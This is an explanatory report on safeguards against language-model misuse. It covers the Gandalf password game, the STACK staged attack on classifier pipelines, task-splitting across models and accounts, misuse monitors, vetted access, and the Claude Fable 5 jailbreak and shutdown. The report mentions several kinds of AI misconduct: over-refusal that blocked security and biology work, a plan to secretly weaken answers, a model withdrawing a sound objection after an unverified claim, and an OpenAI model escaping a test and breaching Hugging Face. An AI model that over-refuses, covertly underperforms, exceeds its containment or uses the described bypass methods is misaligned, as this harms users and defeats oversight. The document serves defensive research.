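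In Gandalf, an online game that the security company Lakera has run since May 2023, players try to talk a language model into giving up a password. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used a special version of the game to collect about 279,000 attacks from 15,448 players in the autumn of 2024. They randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications, and shuffled the order of the middle levels, to make comparisons between defenses fairer. An attack succeeds if the player gets the password, so nobody has to judge how harmful an answer is.

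Pfister and colleagues evaluate defenses with a framework called D-SEC, short for Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model. It treats attackers and legitimate users as separate groups and counts whole sessions, because attackers learn from each reply. The developer tries to maximize

V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R

Q measures security, for example as the share of attackers who never succeed. R measures usefulness to legitimate users, for example as the share of their sessions in which the defense blocks nothing. The developer chooses λ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of R in the overall score. Suppose a strict defense stops 90% of attackers and blocks nothing in 80% of legitimate sessions, while for a lenient defense the figures are 70% and 98%. With λ at 0.2, the strict defense scores higher, 0.88 to 0.76. With λ at 0.8, the lenient one does, 0.92 to 0.82.

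Counting blocked sessions underestimates how much safeguards disrupt ordinary use. When Pfister and colleagues put strict security instructions in the system prompt, the model's answers to ordinary questions became noticeably shorter and different in content, even when it refused nothing.

The first strategy they tested was to narrow what the application does. The table gives the average number of levels players solved in each setting, so a lower number means a harder target.

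| Application | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Chatbot limited to certain topics | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| Text summarizer | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

With every model, both narrow applications were harder to attack than the general chatbot. Pfister and colleagues measured the effect on legitimate users only for the general chatbot, so how much these users lose when an application is narrowed remains unknown. They probably lose little if they use a summarizer only to summarize.

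Combining defenses helped much more. The last level used a word filter, a second language model that checked the exchange, and a long security prompt. Everyone who reached it had already beaten all three separately, but only 2.9% of those who tried beat the combination in the general chatbot. Slightly more than 6% beat it in each of the two narrow applications, perhaps because only the more skilled players got that far. When the researchers sent the last prompt from each session to all three defenses, only 14.5% were stopped by all three, so the defenses were catching different attacks.

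Blocking a message whenever any defense flags it also combines the defenses' false positives. Three defenses can produce eight patterns of flags, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible blocking rules, few enough for a computer to try them all. The best rule depended on λ and could lie between blocking on any flag and blocking only when all three defenses flagged the message.

A defense can also respond to a user's history. Attackers often trigger a filter several times before they find wording that works, so ending the session after repeated flags can stop them first. With the combined defense and a limit of three flags, this stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the individual defenses had caught. To estimate how often the limit would cut off legitimate users, Pfister and colleagues built artificial sessions from prompts drawn at random. Real users tend to stay on one subject, so a chemist who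 triggers the filter once may well do so again, and the true rate could be higher. The limit also does little if an attacker can open a new session.

Lakera employs the people who wrote the study and has a commercial interest in the result. Its summary for a wider audience, *Gandalf the Red* (2025), appears on a page that also advertises Lakera Guard, its product for protecting language model applications. Lakera has released the attack data, so others can check the analysis. Guarding one password is also a narrow task, and the same defenses might do worse against somebody who wants help with a weapon, because there is no fixed string to look for.

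### An attack on the whole pipeline

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of a complete safeguard pipeline. It comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, working with the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers placed the open model Qwen3-14B between an input classifier and an output classifier. They made both classifiers by giving Google's Gemma 2 instructions and a few examples, which worked better than the purpose-built open classifiers they tried. They set the thresholds so that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests. This favors the defender, because few companies could tolerate refusing so many.

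The researchers tested the pipeline on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible innocent purpose. The best ordinary attack, which rewords each request using persuasion techniques, had a 0% success rate even with 40 tries per request. STACK, a staged attack that defeats the components separately and then combines the results, had a 71% success rate. The attacker needed only to send requests and learn which component blocked each failed request, though preparing the attack took 507 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip. PRP, a 2024 forerunner of STACK, defeated a model and its output classifier, but an input classifier could easily have stopped it.

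A second version of the attack was designed for attackers who could not see which component had acted. McKenzie and colleagues prepared it on a substitute pipeline under their own control, and it succeeded on 33% of the requests. Preparation took only 15 hours of computing, and the attack sent the target 40 queries per request, which leaves less for monitoring software to detect. The 33% figure somewhat overstates the attack's success, because the team saved time by checking candidates against the target's individual components.

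The pipeline also lacked two protections that commercial systems may have. Its output classifier read only finished answers. McKenzie and colleagues expect that a classifier scoring each answer as it streams would have stopped the version of the attack prepared on the substitute. Also, neither classifier read the request and the answer together, as Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers do. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), the team's shorter account, adds that the tests covered only English requests, mainly about weapons, and that the models were probably much smaller than commercial ones. The 71% figure is therefore not an estimate for any commercial service. But the team also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately, so the general approach also works on commercial systems.

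### Giving the attacker less to work with

The first remedy McKenzie and colleagues propose is to make all refusals look alike. Claude Opus 4's programming interface revealed which component had blocked a request, and attackers could infer the same about GPT-5, which lets them work on getting past one component at a time. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 tries to get past each of two classifiers. Working on them separately takes about 2,000 tries, but if the attacker can't tell when they have got past only one, finding a combination that works could take up to a million. To make refusals uniform, the developer can have the main model write all of them, including those that a classifier triggers.

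Response times can reveal which layer blocked a request even when the wording of the refusal doesn't. A request that the input classifier blocks normally gets a faster response, because the main model never runs. A service can hide this difference by sending every request through all the stages and discarding the blocked answers at the end. This adds little cost if the filters block less than 1% of traffic, although an attacker can raise the cost by sending many harmful requests. It doesn't fully solve the problem for services that stream their answers, because a user who sees an answer break off halfway can guess that an output classifier stopped it. To hide that layer too, the service would have to hold back every answer until the check is complete.

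Neither of these remedies prevents an attacker from practicing elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend not offering the classifiers, or closely related ones, as open models or through a public moderation service. This is practical for a large developer that trains its own, but a small company that relies on OpenAI's free moderation service or an unmodified Llama Guard can't do it, because anyone can test attacks on the same classifier. Hackett and colleagues slightly improved their attacks on Microsoft's closed detector by practicing on a public one, which suggests that even similar public tools help attackers.

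The last remedy is to use classifiers that differ from public ones, either by training them further on private data or by building them from an unreleased model. Choosing another public model is not enough. A third of the attacks carried over from the substitute pipeline, whose classifiers were based on Qwen3, to the target, which used Gemma 2 and more elaborate instructions. Private training data is probably the best option for a small company, which can collect examples from its own traffic. It also makes outside testing harder, so a developer that keeps its classifiers secret should give selected testers access to them. All these remedies make weaknesses harder to find but do not remove them.

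### What users are told

Uniform refusals conflict with users' claim to know when and why a safeguard has blocked them. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. The service openly passed requests involving restricted cybersecurity or biology to a less capable model. For requests about developing advanced language models, however, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5's own answers less effective without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

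Critics objected immediately. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, they worried that academic researchers would be unable to measure the model's abilities, since a poor result might come from the hidden safeguard. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned." Anthropic gave way the day after the release, promising to move flagged requests visibly to Claude Opus 4.8 and to give developers a reason for each refusal.

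In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard, which resembles the argument for uniform refusals. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. It nevertheless called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff." Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions.

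The critics had the better case, and developers can accept it without giving up uniform refusals. After a refusal, users know to look elsewhere, but they may rely on a deliberately weakened answer. A developer can say that a safeguard acted, and under which policy, without revealing which layer acted or how close the request came to the threshold. A visible switch to another model still leaks some information, because it shows that the main model didn't simply refuse. But visibility also exposes mistakes. Understanding AI's writer noticed that the question "What is protein?" had triggered a switch to the weaker model, and soon afterwards the question worked normally. If the safeguard had been hidden, the writer might have thought that Fable 5 was bad at biology.

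### The price of a universal jailbreak

Outsiders can compare commercial pipelines without knowing how they work by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to get through them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI did this for four models in July 2026. FAR.AI's software combined known jailbreak techniques into many attacks and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts on subjects such as chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker with the same software would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

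It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Grok 4.5 was the weakest, at $58 for an attack that worked in every subject area tested and $24 for one that covered only cyber attacks. Because attackers can choose among models, strong safeguards on two of them do little to stop someone who can get the same help from a third.

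These prices measure the effort of searching with FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices. They are based on a low-effort attacker, and for some models expert involvement increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so the $14,000 figure does not guarantee protection against a skilled attacker with a new idea. The July results cover only four models, and FAR.AI plans to add others as companies release them.

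FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any advanced model should withstand. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. The standard is realistic because it includes only attacks for which some developer already runs a working defense, so a model that fails it is vulnerable to attacks that a competitor has learned to stop. Because the standard covers only known techniques, a model that meets it could still be vulnerable to a new attack.

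## Access limits, monitoring and repair after a breach

A filter that checks messages one at a time can block only harm that is visible in a single message. Someone who wants forbidden help can disguise the answer or split the task into many individually harmless requests. Developers therefore also control who may use a model, look for patterns across conversations and accounts, and prepare to repair the safeguards after an attack succeeds.

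### What filtering by meaning cannot guarantee

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that better classifiers will never make filtering by meaning fully reliable. They begin with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior is on a list of permitted behaviors. Language models write programs, so no filter can sort all of their code correctly. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

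Their next argument covers texts of limited length. Suppose a user tells the model to put its answer x through a reversible code g and output only the coded text g(x). If x is harmful, g(x) is just as harmful to a user who can decode it, so a filter ought to block both. But for any text x that the filter blocks and any text y that it allows, some reversible code turns x into y. A filter that reads only the answer cannot detect which code the user has, so it can never rule out that y is a coded form of x. To be certain of treating a text and its coded forms alike, it has to block everything or allow everything.

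A filter could still catch most of what attackers actually send, because this proof rules out only certainty. It counts y as suspect because a suitable code exists, however unlikely anyone is to use it. In practice, attackers need a code that works without their already knowing the answer, and the model must apply it correctly. Simple codes produce text that looks coded, which a filter can block, though this inconveniences some honest users. Glukhov and colleagues say the proof covers only filters that read the answer alone, not those that also consider the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

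Splitting a task is harder to prevent. Each function in ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, can be ordinary code. A user who requests the functions in separate conversations gets only permissible answers, so even a filter that classifies every answer correctly won't stop them. Even if a filter allows only two answers, a user can treat them as 0 and 1 and extract a forbidden text bit by bit. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, so an ordinary usage limit would stop this attack, though no filter can. An attacker who splits a task also has to know how the parts fit together, and many people who want such help don't. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and use access controls and user monitoring.

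### Harm spread across models and accounts

An attacker can also split a task between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with requests for programs containing a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, refused such requests, and the open model Llama 2 70B usually lacked the skill. Neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, but the combination succeeded 43% of the time because Claude did the difficult harmless part and Llama did the easy harmful part. Claude's help made less difference to Mistral 7B, a weak model whose success rate rose from 24% to 50%. GPT-4 graded the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increase from 3% to 43% is too large to be a grading error.

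Newer safeguards had not closed this gap a year later. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote 50 difficult biology questions that well-guarded models refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when asked directly and 19% under the best ordinary jailbreak. When a weak model broke the questions into innocent-looking ones and combined GPT-5's replies, the share rose to 51%. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were guesses.

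A monitor that reads a whole conversation has a better chance of detecting misuse than one that reads only part of it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of agents. Given one harmful and one harmless transcript, the monitors that judged the agent's actions rated the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time for divided tasks and 99% for prompt injections. Monitors that judged the content of the messages did little better than chance on injections.

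A monitor also has to warn at the right time, because an early warning may interrupt legitimate work and a late one can't bring back stolen data. Pramod and colleagues therefore counted a warning only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the attacker's goal. For divided tasks, this window was typically ten messages long, and every monitor did poorly at warning within it.

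Attackers can avoid both kinds of monitor by using several accounts. In 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets. The attackers' software divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work, and Anthropic recognized the campaign only by combining evidence from separate sessions. The same year, OpenAI reported that people had used its models to apply for jobs under false identities. A cover letter or an interview answer does not look suspicious, so investigators had to compare many users' requests.

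*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that automates this kind of comparison. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with requests of similar meaning from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and checks whether they belong to one attack. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

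In a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 66% of divided attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor that checked each conversation separately. Both monitors wrongly refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. That rate is high for a commercial service, and real traffic contains far more harmless conversations per attack. The first monitor also caught people who repeated ordinary jailbreaks under new account names, because these people reused variants of the same wording.

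Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if attackers can keep opening accounts that the service cannot connect, and can retry after each block, no request monitor, including one that groups requests by meaning, can reliably stop divided tasks while keeping wrongful blocks rare.

### Vetted users and unproven claims

Developers can make new identities harder to obtain, or reserve the riskiest abilities for people they have vetted. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the general approach, in which the developer lets people use a model, usually through a cloud service, without giving them its software or letting them modify it. The aim is to keep dangerous abilities from becoming widely available while still offering the safe ones.

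Anthropic applied this idea in June 2026 by releasing one underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Later that month, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked for a staggered release. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become the default.

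Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study of logs from attackers' own computers, strengthened the case for vetting. Most of the attackers needed no sophisticated jailbreak. They said that they owned the equipment or were taking part in a security competition, and the model usually complied. Some also split risky work across sessions. In one case, the model rightly objected that a bulk-mail operator's messages implied a relationship with the recipients that might not exist. The operator made a single unverified claim about where the addresses came from, and the model withdrew its objection and added an excuse of its own.

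Attackers accidentally exposed these logs online, as Axios reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. An access program, unlike a model, can check a customer's employer and authorization before the first request. Customer accounts still need monitoring afterwards, because some of the attackers appeared to be using compromised company accounts, according to Axios. Vetting also can't stop attackers from using models that anyone can download. Cisco Talos saw one attacker abandon a model that refused and finish the task with an uncensored one.

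### Repair from a few examples

Some attacks will get through. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a developer could block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing very few examples. In their best method, a language model takes one successful jailbreak and writes up to 1,000 variants that apply the same technique to other harmful subjects. The developer then retrains an input classifier on these variants together with harmless requests, and sets its threshold so that it refuses about as many requests as before.

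Peng and colleagues tested this with six jailbreak techniques and three models. After one example of each technique, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for further attacks of the same kind, and more than 15-fold for altered versions that the classifier had not been trained on. Most of the benefit came from training on variants of the examples. The retrained classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks when it had only the original examples, compared with 1.3% when it also had the variants.

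A fast response helps only if the developer notices the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a later review can recognize a successful attack, which is reasonable for an answer full of forbidden instructions but not for a task split into harmless pieces. Their method is also a poor main defense where one answer can do serious damage. It works best when an attacker needs help over days or weeks, because the developer can then block the jailbreak before the attacker finishes.

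### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its safeguards included safety training, classifiers, access controls and later analysis of misuse. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the release. Cybersecurity was the hardest subject because most of its techniques are dual use, serving both attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

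| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, developing attack code | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available tools can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
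| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

The blocks in the last two rows result from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model.

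Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way around the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the US Treasury Secretary.

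On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to the Center for AI Safety, the government acted out of national security concerns about the models' cybersecurity abilities. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic later tested this claim, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model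 Kimi K2.7 among the models that identified the same flaws. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack demonstration.

This is good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have produced with harder targets, and officials could not have known that on June 12. Anthropic's categories also place developing attack code under high risk, so the government had some reason to see the bypass as more than an intrusion into the safety margin. The security expert Bruce Schneier stressed in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) how briefly the restriction had held. But a total shutdown was a very blunt response to a narrow bypass, and it also cut off the vetted defenders using Mythos 5.

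Anthropic repaired the gap much as Peng and colleagues had proposed, by training an improved classifier to recognize the reported behavior. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. That figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and altered versions may well succeed more often. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

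Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1. According to the Center for AI Safety, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

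### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

The company and the government had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks for which the same technique works.
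- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for example if no repair is possible in the near term, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is level 0, whatever its other scores.

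Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same output today would rate zero because every scanner detects it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's report would also rate zero.

Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools is sensible because it directs urgent work to those that change what attackers can do. But the result then depends heavily on one judgment, which assessors may have to make from a handful of outputs. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would rate. Independent assessors could reduce this conflict of interest, provided they can test the technique on harder targets before scoring it.

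### The cost of a wide margin

The safety margin also kept outside testers from fully measuring Fable 5, because the model refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test.

Biology had the widest block. When Fable 5 launched, almost every biology question went to a less capable model, because Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could substantially help someone developing a biological weapon. The company chose this over delaying the whole release by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's tests, the August 7 update cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly for questions about health and education. Requests involving virology,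 toxicology or molecular design still go to that model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug research. Anthropic offers life scientists a separate verification program with more permissive safeguards.

Anthropic also narrowed the cybersecurity block. According to the company, the later Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code and produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. Finding vulnerabilities was the main activity in the Amazon report, so Anthropic now generally permits much of what it hurried to block in June.

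Security workers still object that such safeguards slow them down more than they slow attackers. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) gives an example from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions, and most organizations could not have switched as quickly.

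In logs from Cisco Talos, where Bianco works, false claims of permission often seem to succeed. Judging by the two accounts, a filter can stop an honest investigator and let through a criminal with a plausible story. Making the filter less strict for everyone would help both. Verified access separates them better, but a security team has to obtain it before an incident to allow time for vetting. Bianco recommends that teams also track how often their models refuse and keep a tested alternative ready.
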